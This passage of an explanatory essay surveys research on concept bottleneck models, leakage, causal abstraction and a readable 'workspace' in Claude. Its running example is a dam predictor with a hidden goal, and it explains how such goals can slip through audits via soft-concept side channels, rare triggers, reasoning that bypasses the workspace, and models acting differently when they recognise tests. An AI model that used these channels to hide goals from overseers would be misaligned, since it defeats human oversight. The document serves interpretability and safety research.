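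### Training the two parts

Every training example comes with the correct concepts and the correct label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training: the extractor learns to predict the concepts, and the executor separately learns to predict the label from the true concepts. Developers connect the two parts afterwards.
- Sequential training: the extractor learns first, and the executor then learns from the extractor's predictions.
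- Joint training: both parts learn together by minimising (error in the label) + λ × (error in the concepts). If λ is small, the extractor can distort the concepts to improve the label.

| Training | Knee grade, root mean square error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

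The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, and on the birds joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy. All three methods also predicted the concepts well, getting only about 3 percent of the bird attributes wrong. Koh and colleagues took low concept error as evidence that the network's concepts matched the real ones. Later experiments showed that a network can predict a concept accurately and still encode far more information in it than the concept's name implies.

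### An extra bit in the second decimal place

Concepts can be hard or soft. A hard concept is either true or false, usually because the developers round the extractor's probability at 0.5. A soft concept is the probability itself.

Suppose the contract comes up for renewal every second year and the true chance of a gate fault is always 0.725, but an extractor puts it at 0.71 in ordinary years and 0.74 in renewal years. As a hard concept, "gate fault" is true every year, so it gives the executor no information about the contract. As a soft concept, it identifies the renewal years exactly, which gives the executor one bit of information each year.

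This bit would have little effect on the dam's public arithmetic, because moving from 0.71 to 0.74 raises the forecast by less than 0.008. But a trained executor can learn to treat any value above 0.725 as a signal without anyone designing the code, and it will tend to do so if this makes its labels more accurate.

The distortion also barely reduces the extractor's accuracy. Its logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy for probabilities, worsens by an average of about 0.0008 bits a year. An analyst who compared the stated probabilities with real faults would need records from several thousand gates to notice the error.

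*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that soft concepts add about the label for someone who already knows the hard ones:

leakage = H(label | hard concepts) − H(label | hard and soft concepts).

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose the label is whether the operator ordered repairs, and the operator ordered them in every renewal year and no other. The hard concept leaves one bit of uncertainty about the label and the soft concept leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

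### Testing one concept at a time

If a concept carries only what its name implies, a network restricted to that concept shouldn't predict the label better than the concept's true value does. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the knee x-rays. They trained a separate network for each of the ten concepts and compared it with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept:

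| Source of the concept values | Error with one concept, range | Error with one concept, average | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained network did almost as well with one concept as with all ten. That concept's value must have become a general estimate of how bad the arthritis was, whatever the concept was called. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only method that makes concepts represent what they are named for. They acknowledge that the result depends on λ, which they set to the same value as Koh and colleagues did.

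Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a bird photograph influenced each concept. "Wing pattern" responded to the whole bird, and "leg colour" didn't respond to the leg. This happened with independent training too, so even that method may not produce concepts that depend on the right evidence. But the maps are weaker evidence than the error rates, because the researchers suspect that existing mapping methods may not suit these networks.

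### Leakage without joint training

In sequential training, the extractor learns without any information about the label, so training does not reward it for encoding extra information in its concepts. But in the table above, its concepts were still slightly more useful than the true values. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*.

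In one experiment, researchers trained an extractor to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", from pictures of handwritten digits. They had removed all the fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were false for every picture. An executor then had to tell whether each digit was odd or even from the extractor's probabilities. The true concepts would have given 50 percent accuracy, but the executor reached 69 percent.

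This happened because a probability reflects how close a picture is to a concept's boundary. For example, a 7 might look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does, and so get a slightly higher probability. The extractor sorts the pictures this way incidentally, and the executor learns to use the sorting.

Even meaningless concepts leak. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of possible pictures and used "falls on this side of the boundary" as a concept. They then measured how well different numbers of these concepts predicted whether a digit was even:

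| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that used the pictures directly reached 99 percent. The middle column matters most for large causal models because its concepts are strictly true or false, so the network can't use decimals to carry extra information. The concepts together still reveal a lot about the picture, even though each one reveals little. An executor with access to thousands of accurately labeled variables might also be able to work out the contract's status from a combination of them, even if none was a suspicious proxy.

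Another of their experiments most closely resembles a hidden goal, because it left a relevant variable off the list of concepts. Each data point had three independent coordinates, and the label was whether at least two of them were positive. The network had concepts for the signs of the first two coordinates but not the third. When those two signs disagree, the label depends entirely on the third, so predictions based only on the first two can be right at most 75 percent of the time. Jointly trained networks were right more than 90 percent of the time when λ was small, because information about the third sign had leaked into both named concepts.

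Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the network an extra, unnamed variable, hoping the missing information would collect there. It didn't do so reliably, and the named concepts still leaked. Forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated with one another didn't stop the leakage either, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

### What the remedies cost

Hard concepts remove the decimals, but they also discard the extractor's genuine uncertainty. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes an alternative from Havasi and colleagues (2022), which averages predictions over random true-or-false settings drawn from the extractor's probabilities, as the Scientist AI does with its statements. With one concept, moving its probability from 0.71 to 0.74 can change the answer by only 3 percent of the difference between the predictions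 for "true" and "false". The probability can still carry an extra bit of information, but the executor can't amplify its effect. The Scientist AI would have some of this protection if the other routes for extra information were closed.

Havasi and colleagues also added a side channel from the input to the executor to try to recover the accuracy that hard concepts lose. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that this can improve performance but makes the network harder to interpret and correct through its concepts. The side channel would defeat the purpose of the bottleneck for someone looking for a hidden goal.

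*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) points out that an independently trained executor learns from perfect concepts but has to work with imperfect predictions when it is used. On the bird dataset, independently trained networks made about a fifth more errors than jointly trained ones, so developers judged on accuracy would be tempted to choose the method that leaks most.

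*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) identifies the underlying difficulty by distinguishing sufficient variables from minimal ones. A variable is sufficient if it keeps all the information about its concept, and minimal if it contains no other information. Rewarding an extractor for predicting concepts accurately encourages sufficient variables but does little to make them minimal.

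### Measuring leakage

Leakage doesn't lower a network's accuracy, so ordinary tests miss it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that classified people as male or female and stored the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The paper measures leakage by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones. If the second classifier predicts the labels more accurately, the predicted concepts must contain information that the true concepts don't.

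In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate the extra information directly. They tested their measure on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. It followed the trends they expected, but its stability depended on the classifier they used for the estimate. They left applying it to real-world datasets for future work.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true ones do. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and the leakiest design scored 0.108. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002, but this is because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) avoids this problem by also counting information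 that bypasses the concepts as leakage.

These scores can also miss a hidden goal, because they mostly measure extra information about the label, and a goal can depend on something unrelated to it. Suppose the label is whether the dam breached, and the contract has no effect on breaches. The extractor that writes 0.71 or 0.74 would get a leakage score of zero, although its concept reveals the contract's status perfectly. Training on honest records of breaches would not reward an executor for using this information, so the scores would catch ordinary leakage but could miss a system that had picked up a hidden goal in some other way.

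### Taking the concepts from the network

Much leakage occurs because the list of concepts is too short for the task. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds the list from what an ordinary network has already learned. Antonio De Santis told MIT News that because training rewards performance, "the model might secretly use concepts we are unaware of".

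The researchers start with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the original network's internal activity into a limited number of features. A language model that can also process images then names each feature. According to MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, the language model also marks which concepts are present in each image, and the researchers train a new module to recognise them. The original network then has to make its predictions through that module.

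To limit leakage, De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts contribute to each decision and compare models at the same count. Their models consistently outperformed earlier concept bottlenecks in these comparisons. When few concepts contribute to a decision, there is less room for leaked information to accumulate across them, as Mahinpei and colleagues found it did with 100 random concepts.

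This approach could help with hidden goals, because a variable that nobody thought to list might turn up among the network's own features. But the language model is still guessing what to call those features. Suppose the original network had a feature for "gate faulty or contract up for renewal", and the language model called it "gate fault" and marked only real gate faults. The new module would learn to detect gate faults, so its forecasts might be more honest than the original network's, but the auditors would not find out that the original network tracked the contract.

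### A Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

In one case, a readable bottleneck did expose a wrong objective. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built game-playing systems called successive concept bottleneck agents. Such an agent first lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position. Functions written by people then compute relations between the objects, such as vertical distance. Finally, a decision tree uses these values to choose an action. The researchers trained a small neural network and then fitted the tree to its decisions. The tree itself plays the game, so a reader can follow the actual path to each move.

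In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The researchers read the path behind one of the agent's moves and found that the move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent was largely ignoring the ball. This worked because the game makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are correlated at 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

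To test this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary deep networks trained on the original game. Maps of the pixels that influenced those networks had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles, and had not revealed the problem.

The correction was simple. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, and agents trained without it could play both versions of the game. In the ordinary version, the scores would never have revealed the problem:

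| Player | Score in ordinary Pong |
|---|---|
| Readable agent with the opponent on its list | 17.2 |
| Readable agent without the opponent on its list | 17.5 |
| Deep network | 16.4 |
| Human | 14.6 |
| Random play | −20.7 |

Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, because the agent had learned a side-goal that matched the intended goal only during training. But the agent might equally have been trying to return the ball and using the opponent's paddle to locate it. The tree doesn't show whether the goal or the cue was wrong. The researchers could fix the problem without knowing which it was, just as the dam's operator could fix a predictor that responded to the contractor's fee.

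Their example from the game Kangaroo is more clearly about goals. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but the game awards more points for punching monkeys. Agents learned to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys. An additional reward for moving towards the baby led the readable agents to complete the level. The agents had pursued what the original reward favored, so the mistake was in the reward, not in what they had learned from it.

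The Pong agent's variables had accurate names because the researchers read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory and computed the relations with fixed code, so training couldn't change what the names referred to. The researchers also knew that a Pong player ought to watch the ball, so they recognized the agent's reliance on the paddle as wrong as soon as they saw it.

Removing a suspicious variable works only if the executor can't reconstruct it from the others. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects, such as distance, but kept the objects' positions, the decision trees did worse in six of nine games. Agents that used a neural network instead of a tree did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can calculate a distance from two positions. An operator who deleted "contract" from the dam model would have to check whether a learned executor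 could still infer it from the remaining variables.

Readability also doesn't stop agents from learning shortcuts. The game with the invisible opponent comes from *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on 32 such variations, focusing on ones that simplified the games. Both deep networks and readable agents, including those of Delfosse and colleagues, did worse than in the original games. The bottleneck helped with Pong because somebody read the tree and acted on what it showed.

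### Messages that change what an agent does

A different approach leaves the network's internal computation unrestricted but trains the network to depend on what it reports about itself. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, tried this with an agent in a virtual building with five rooms. The four outer rooms each contained a duck with a made-up tag, such as "dax", and the agent was told to find one of the ducks. The tags usually stayed in place from one trial to the next but had a 10 percent chance of being shuffled, so the agent had to remember where each tag was and notice when its memory was out of date.

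At every step, the agent also produced a message stating which room each tag was in. Roy and colleagues call these messages correlationally faithful if the agent goes where its message implies it will go, and causally faithful if changing the message makes the agent go where the new message implies. Only causal faithfulness shows that behaviour depends on the message. Testing for it is much like editing the stated model to find out whether it is a bottleneck.

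The simplest version read the message from the agent's memory and did nothing else with it. These messages matched the agent's behaviour fairly well, but changing them couldn't affect that behaviour. Feeding each message back to the agent as an input made almost no difference, because the agent's memory already contained the same information.

Causal self-talk removes this redundancy. During training, the researchers sometimes replaced the agent's memory with its memory from the start of the episode, but let it keep its latest message. The message was then its only source of information about what it had learned since. They tried three training objectives for these moments:

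- The agent had to go on earning rewards.
- It had to behave as it would have with its full memory.
- It had to reconstruct the lost memory from the message.

All three made the messages much more causally faithful, and rewarding the agent for finding ducks worked best. The agents still learned to play about equally well. The method worked less well when the messages were sentences that mentioned a single tag, and reconstructing the memory then gave no useful result. The researchers could also control the agent through its messages. When the tags moved on every trial, inserting a message with the new locations helped the agent find the right duck.

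Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were limited because, to change the agent's message effectively, they also had to reset its memory. The results therefore show only that the agent follows its message when it has little else to rely on. In normal operation its memory is intact, so an agent with a goal of its own could keep the relevant information there while its messages about the ducks remained accurate. The messages also described only the agent's beliefs about the rooms, and the researchers trained them against the true locations. There is no comparable record of an agent's true goals. A similar question about what the agent actually uses arises when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

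### From small networks to a system with its own goal

In the leakage experiments, concepts carried information that their names didn't suggest, even though none of the networks had any representation of a reader or any incentive to mislead one. Developers therefore can't assume that a variable's meaning matches its name just because its values are accurate. A more capable extractor would probably have more ways to encode extra information, but these experiments don't show how likely it would be to use them to pursue a goal.

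Researchers could also check the experiments against known answers. They could measure leakage because they had the true concepts, and recognise the Pong agent's mistake because they understood the game. Independent training, which leaked least in the one-concept test, would be impossible for variables nobody can measure, such as the confidence of a bank's customers.

A more direct test would be to plant a goal and ask people to find it. Researchers could train an extractor for a simulated dam on data that favoured the contractor, and give auditors only the finished causal model. They could repeat the test with hard concepts, soft concepts and a learned executor, and record how often the auditors identified the contract as the reason for the extra repairs. Repeating it with longer lists of variables would show whether auditors can still find the goal when the model is too large to read in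 full.

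## Can one stated model fit several different computations?

Suppose two variables, X and Y, are each 1 half the time and have the same value 90 percent of the time. "X causes Y" fits these figures if Y copies X with probability 0.9. "Y causes X" fits them equally well if X copies Y with probability 0.9. Both models give the same frequency for every combination of values, so further observation can't favour either one. Statisticians call such models observationally equivalent. A third model also fits, in which an unseen cause drives both variables. The three differ only in what they predict about interventions:

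| Model | Chance that Y = 1 under do(X = 1) | Chance that X = 1 under do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| An unseen cause drives both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A hidden goal could influence this choice. Let X be debris at the dam's gate and Y be overheating in the gate's motor, and suppose the contractor sells debris removal. If debris causes overheating, keeping the gate clear cuts the chance of overheating from 0.5 to 0.1. If the overheating comes first, because a hot motor cuts out and stops the gate from flushing debris away, clearing the debris leaves the chance at 0.5. An extractor that favoured the contractor could draw the arrow from debris to overheating without writing any number that the records contradict. A system that gave the two arrows equal weight, as the Scientist AI's averaging might, would put the chance of overheating after a clean-up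 at 0.3. That figure reflects the uncertainty about the arrow, but the true chance is either 0.1 or 0.5.

Passive observation can sometimes show which way the arrows point. In the original dam model, rain and gate faults are independent across all years but related among years with a breach. A fault was present in 69 percent of breaches without heavy rain and 40 percent of those with it, because heavy rain can explain a breach without a fault. If the arrows ran from the breach to rain and the fault instead, rain and faults would be related across all years.

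An engineer can test whether debris causes overheating at the dam by clearing the gate, but testing whether a predictor uses debris to reach its forecast requires intervening on the network. The answers can differ, because the network might faithfully implement a wrong causal model of the dam. Someone might also write down the right causal model of the dam and wrongly present it as an account of how the network computes.

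### Can a forecaster's weights settle the arrows?

A network that learns to forecast may not learn the world's true causal arrows, so an extractor may not be able to read them from its weights. *Causal Local States* (2026) points out that the structure that gives the best forecasts from limited data need not be the true causal graph. Some arrows hardly affect accuracy. An unseen common cause can also make one variable useful for forecasting another when neither causes the other, and methods for discovering causal graphs are designed to filter out such links.

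Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) tested this hope in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*. They trained a Mamba network to predict the next step of several time series at once. One matrix carries the variables into the network's inner layer and another carries the result out. The researchers multiplied the two matrices and treated the size of each entry in the product as the strength of a causal arrow between two variables. The "prediction bottleneck" of the title is the inner layer, which has no named variables and so is not a causal bottleneck.

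In early experiments on artificial data, the method seemed to recover the true arrows and to work for other kinds of network. It also seemed to gain more than ordinary regression from data that included interventions, in all 12 settings the researchers tried. They then ran five tests of these claims, scoring each method by the probability that it ranks a true arrow above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

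| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Try other types of network | A plain linear network did as well as Mamba or better on all six artificial datasets |
| Compare with well-tuned regression | The bottleneck recovered the arrows better in 6 of 48 settings and forecast better in none |
| Use a benchmark with clearly known arrows | Mamba scored 0.722, and an established causal-discovery method scored 0.986 |
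| Match the amount of data and use proper interventions | About 60 percent of the advantage came from extra data, and the rest disappeared under do(X = c) |
| Give a classical method the same interventions | It gained up to 0.095, compared with at most 0.054 for the bottleneck |

The fourth test revealed two mistakes. The runs with interventions had included more data than the runs without them. The interventions had also replaced a variable with fresh random noise at every step, whereas a standard intervention holds it constant. With constant values, the advantage from interventions was statistically significant in only 3 of the 12 settings. An earlier repeat with 20 random starts had found a highly significant effect because it used the same flawed design.

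Lade and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods can depend on which links are counted as causal. Their climate data included two indices that measure the same physical signal with opposite signs. When they counted the links between these indices as causal, Granger causality, a classical method that tests whether one series' past helps to predict another, ranked first of six. When they removed those links, it ranked last and the Mamba network ranked first.

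Three narrow findings held up: the bottleneck beat regression in one setting with mildly nonlinear data, improved more with additional observations, and handled partly corrupted data better. The researchers don't propose it for discovering causes.

The experiments used one simple way of reading weights, on small networks, so a better method might still succeed. The result is also compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which shows that a causal model can be recovered from an agent that keeps making good decisions under a wide range of interventions. A network that only forecasts an undisturbed series doesn't have to be that robust. At the dam, causal arrows read from a forecaster's weights would be hypotheses for engineers to test.

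### Swapping values inside a network

Researchers use causal abstraction to find out how a network computes. A stated model is a causal abstraction of a network if changing any variable in the model has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network. A Stanford AI Lab blog post illustrates the idea with a small network that adds three numbers. Its hidden layer, between the inputs and the output, has three neurons (L1, L2 and L3).

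Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum, stores the third number separately, and then adds the two. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the stated model on 1, 3 and 5. The partial sum is 4 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6. The partial sum is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Go back to 1, 3 and 5, but replace the partial sum of 4 with the 9 from the other run. The stated model now outputs 9 + 5 = 14.
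4. Guess which neuron holds the partial sum, say L3. Run the network on 1, 3 and 5, but copy in the value that L3 had when the inputs were 4, 5 and 6.
5. If the network also outputs 14, that is evidence that L3 holds the partial sum.

This is called an interchange intervention, and it can distinguish hypotheses that ordinary tests can't. A network that added the last two numbers first would also output 9 and 15. But its partial sum on the second input would be 11, and copying that into the first run would give 1 + 11 = 12.

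If swapping L3's value produces the output the stated model predicts on all inputs, L3 plays the role of the partial sum. The same test can show whether L1 holds the third number, and it may show that L2 does nothing. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score badly on this measure if it computes its answers differently from the stated model.

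It is hard to guess where in a network to look for a variable. The variable might occupy one neuron, part of a neuron's range or a pattern across many neurons, so a large network has an enormous number of possible matches. The Stanford AI Lab post says researchers can use methods that need less computation to pick out promising locations. If they control the training, they can instead train the network to respond to swaps as the stated model does, so that it outputs 14 when L3 receives the value for 4 + 5.

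Developers could train a dam predictor this way to use rain and gate faults as the stated model specifies. This would constrain the network more than a description written afterwards, but less than a causal bottleneck would. The training would reward the right responses only to the swaps it included, and the network would still have other routes from input to output.

### When the translation does the work

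Networks often spread a variable across many neurons, so researchers usually translate a layer's activity into new coordinates before a swap and translate it back afterwards. This translation is called an alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if there is no limit on how complex the map can be, any network that performs a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that performs the same task.

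The proof needs a few assumptions, which the researchers consider reasonable. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep enough information to tell all the inputs apart, and for each possible output, every layer must have some pattern of activity that produces it. The network must also have enough layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Under these assumptions, a sufficiently complex map can identify the input from the layer's activity and compute the algorithm's variables for that input, whether or not the network does. After a swap, the map can set the layer's activity to whatever makes the later layers give the required answer. The network can then pass the test for implementing the algorithm even though the map does the computation.

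Experiments showed that maps like this can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi and in which Kristi gives something away. The sentence stops just before the recipient's name, and the model must predict "Juana". The stated algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tried to match this algorithm to four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task. Yet complex maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size even when their weights were random and they had learned nothing.

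One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can mix and rotate the coordinates but can't carry out complicated computations themselves. To test this, the researchers trained small networks to use a known algorithm. The task was to determine whether a formula about three conditions, A, B and C, was true. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. Another, which always gives the same answer, computes "A or C", then checks whether both that and B are true.

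The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. With linear maps, the first algorithm scored almost perfectly on the first network from the second layer on, while the second algorithm scored about 75 percent. On the second network, the first algorithm scored about 65 percent. The researchers could therefore use linear maps to identify the right algorithm in both cases. With complex maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly, so the researchers could no longer tell which one a network used.

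Restricting the map to linear ones is useful only if the network stores the relevant variables linearly. There is evidence that some networks store some information in other ways, and a linear map could miss a hidden goal stored nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these maps can supply part of the answer.

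Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. In a further experiment with the largest Pythia model, the researchers fitted the map on one set of names and tested it on another. Even complex maps failed on the model with random weights but still matched the trained model perfectly. The earlier success with random weights had probably depended on familiar names. This is good evidence for testing on new inputs, but distinguishing a trained network from an untrained one is easier than determining which of two algorithms a trained network uses.

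### Forty-five thousand explanations

The ambiguity can arise even with simple maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search exhaustively for explanations of how it worked.

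They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then asked which logical step each neuron in a circuit could stand for, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms. A perfect score on the swap test therefore didn't show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

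Larger networks allowed more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction stopped at about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

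These networks are tiny compared with language models, and the problem might be smaller in networks that have to use more of their capacity. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but say someone would have to show why the problem goes away. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that needing one more neuron than a rival makes an explanation wrong. A stricter standard could require an explanation to account for all of the network's activity, including the parts it would otherwise leave out.

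They also consider accepting several explanations, as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

This pragmatic answer is mostly sufficient for someone looking for a hidden goal. Apart from random noise, the XOR network has only four possible inputs, and all the explanations give the same output for each, so it hardly matters which neuron does what. But a dam predictor that reads the operator's correspondence has far more possible inputs than anyone could test. Two explanations of that predictor could give the same outputs on every tested input but different outputs on untested inputs that benefit the contractor.

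A causal bottleneck with a short, public executor removes part of this ambiguity, because readers can see how the code calculates the forecast. The extractor is still ambiguous, because an honest extractor and a human simulator could both assign a fault probability of 0.1 and fit all the available records. Leakage is another way one stated model could fit several computations.

### A readable workspace inside a language model

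Ordinary language models have no built-in list of named variables, but part of their internal activity may still be readable. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several versions of Anthropic's Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once, while most processing happens outside awareness. Anthropic's introduction for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts adjusting one's posture, which people do without noticing, with deliberately planning a shopping trip.

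For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers measured how a small change in the model's internal activity affects its tendency to output that word, immediately or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. This gives each word a direction in that activity. The strongest directions at any moment give a short list of words the model is disposed to output, though it may never output them. The researchers treat combinations of a few of these directions, usually 25 at most, as the workspace.

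For example, researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the workspace, though neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Intervening on the computation this way gives much better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a word that appears beside the answer.

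To find out whether the workspace matters more than the rest of the activity, they split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the workspace and a part outside it. They then swapped each part separately. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. In another, it had to answer questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider:

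| Part swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Final answer changed to match the new step |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the workspace | 59% | 61% |
| Outside the workspace | 5% | 28% |

When the researchers kept the relevant part of the workspace fixed during the swap, the figure fell from 28 percent to 6 percent. The part outside the workspace had apparently worked mostly by changing what later appeared inside it.

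The workspace accounts for up to a tenth of the variance in the model's activity, depending on the layer. That share doesn't measure how much of the computation passes through the workspace, because the swaps show that a small part of the activity can decide the answer, and much of the activity can be irrelevant to the question. When the workspace was suppressed, the model could still write fluently and do many routine tasks, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

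Some tasks clearly bypass the workspace, even when it contains relevant information. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence.

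In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke each line at about the right place. To do this it had to keep track of the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the workspace until the researchers asked how long a line was. Changing those numbers changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines.

This matters for hidden goals because a model can act on information that its readable workspace doesn't contain. A plan with several unstated steps resembles the tasks that passed through the workspace, so a reader might well see part of it. A habit from training might bypass the workspace, as the line breaks did. For example, a dam predictor that had learned to raise its forecasts in years when the contract was up for renewal could do so without any word for the contract appearing in the workspace.

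Gurnee and colleagues found revealing words in two models trained to misbehave. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that score models during training, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in one inclined to write malicious code. These results are encouraging, but they show only that some trained misbehaviour reaches the workspace. The method also reads the workspace only approximately, its basic version is limited to concepts that the model can express as a single unit of text, and the rest of the model's activity remains a side channel.

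### Goals that no test has activated

Suppose the dam predictor raises its forecast only when the contract is up for renewal and the operator's correspondence shows that nobody plans to inspect the gate. Both conditions hold in one forecast out of 10,000. A stated model that leaves out this rule would still match the predictor on 99.99 percent of forecasts, which would appear as 100 percent in many reports.

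If an analyst tested 1,000 randomly chosen cases, there would be about a 90 percent chance that none included the combination. The analyst would need about 30,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. They would then have to notice one unusual forecast and not dismiss it as an error.

Interchange interventions may not solve this, because they usually copy activity that real inputs have produced. If the trigger is a single phrase that no test input contains, the copied activity won't represent that phrase, and the result of every swap could match what an honest model predicts.

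Copying activity between test cases can help when the trigger is a combination of conditions. For example, if the tests include renewal years with a planned inspection and ordinary years without one, copying the activity that represents inspection plans from an ordinary year into a renewal year could create the missing combination, a renewal year with no planned inspection, and set off the rule. This works only if the network stores the two facts separately and the analyst tries the right pair. With 1,000 candidate variables, there are 499,500 pairs, and a trigger could require three or more conditions.

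The experiment with new names suggests that deliberately unfamiliar inputs are more useful than additional familiar ones. But the researchers already knew that names mattered to the task, so they changed those. An analyst at the dam who hasn't thought of the contract or the inspection has no obvious reason to change either.

Monitoring the workspace has one advantage over testing: it can continue while the predictor is in use, so nobody has to guess the trigger beforehand. When the rare combination occurs, words about the contract might appear during a forecast about the gate, and the operator could investigate before ordering repairs. Monitoring may reveal nothing before then, and if the rule works like a habit, it may reveal nothing even when the combination occurs.

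The workspace could also help with one trigger, the model's recognition that someone is testing it. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the workspace during safety evaluations, and that suppressing them could bring out harmful behaviour that had otherwise stayed hidden. Analysts could use this method to look for goals that become active only outside tests, as long as the model's recognition of the test passes through the workspace.

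A reader of public code can find a rule about renewal years with no inspection, even if that rule has never run. A learned extractor has no comparable text to read, but it could rarely detect the trigger if it received only the gate's own records.

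## When does written reasoning carry a model's decision?

The chain of thought is the largest existing test of a readable bottleneck. Developers train reasoning models to write at length before they answer or act, and some run automated monitors that search this text for signs of misbehaviour. If the text carries the model's decision, a hidden goal might have to appear in it, much as it would in an explicit causal model.

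A language model forecasting for the dam would read the inspection logs and the operator's correspondence, write a page about the rain and the gate, and then give a probability. This is looser than a causal bottleneck. The model can still use the correspondence when it gives the probability, which leaves a side channel. The network also does much computation between words, and none of it appears in the text. The same network writes the page and gives the probability, so it is both the extractor and the executor.

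### Why hard problems need text

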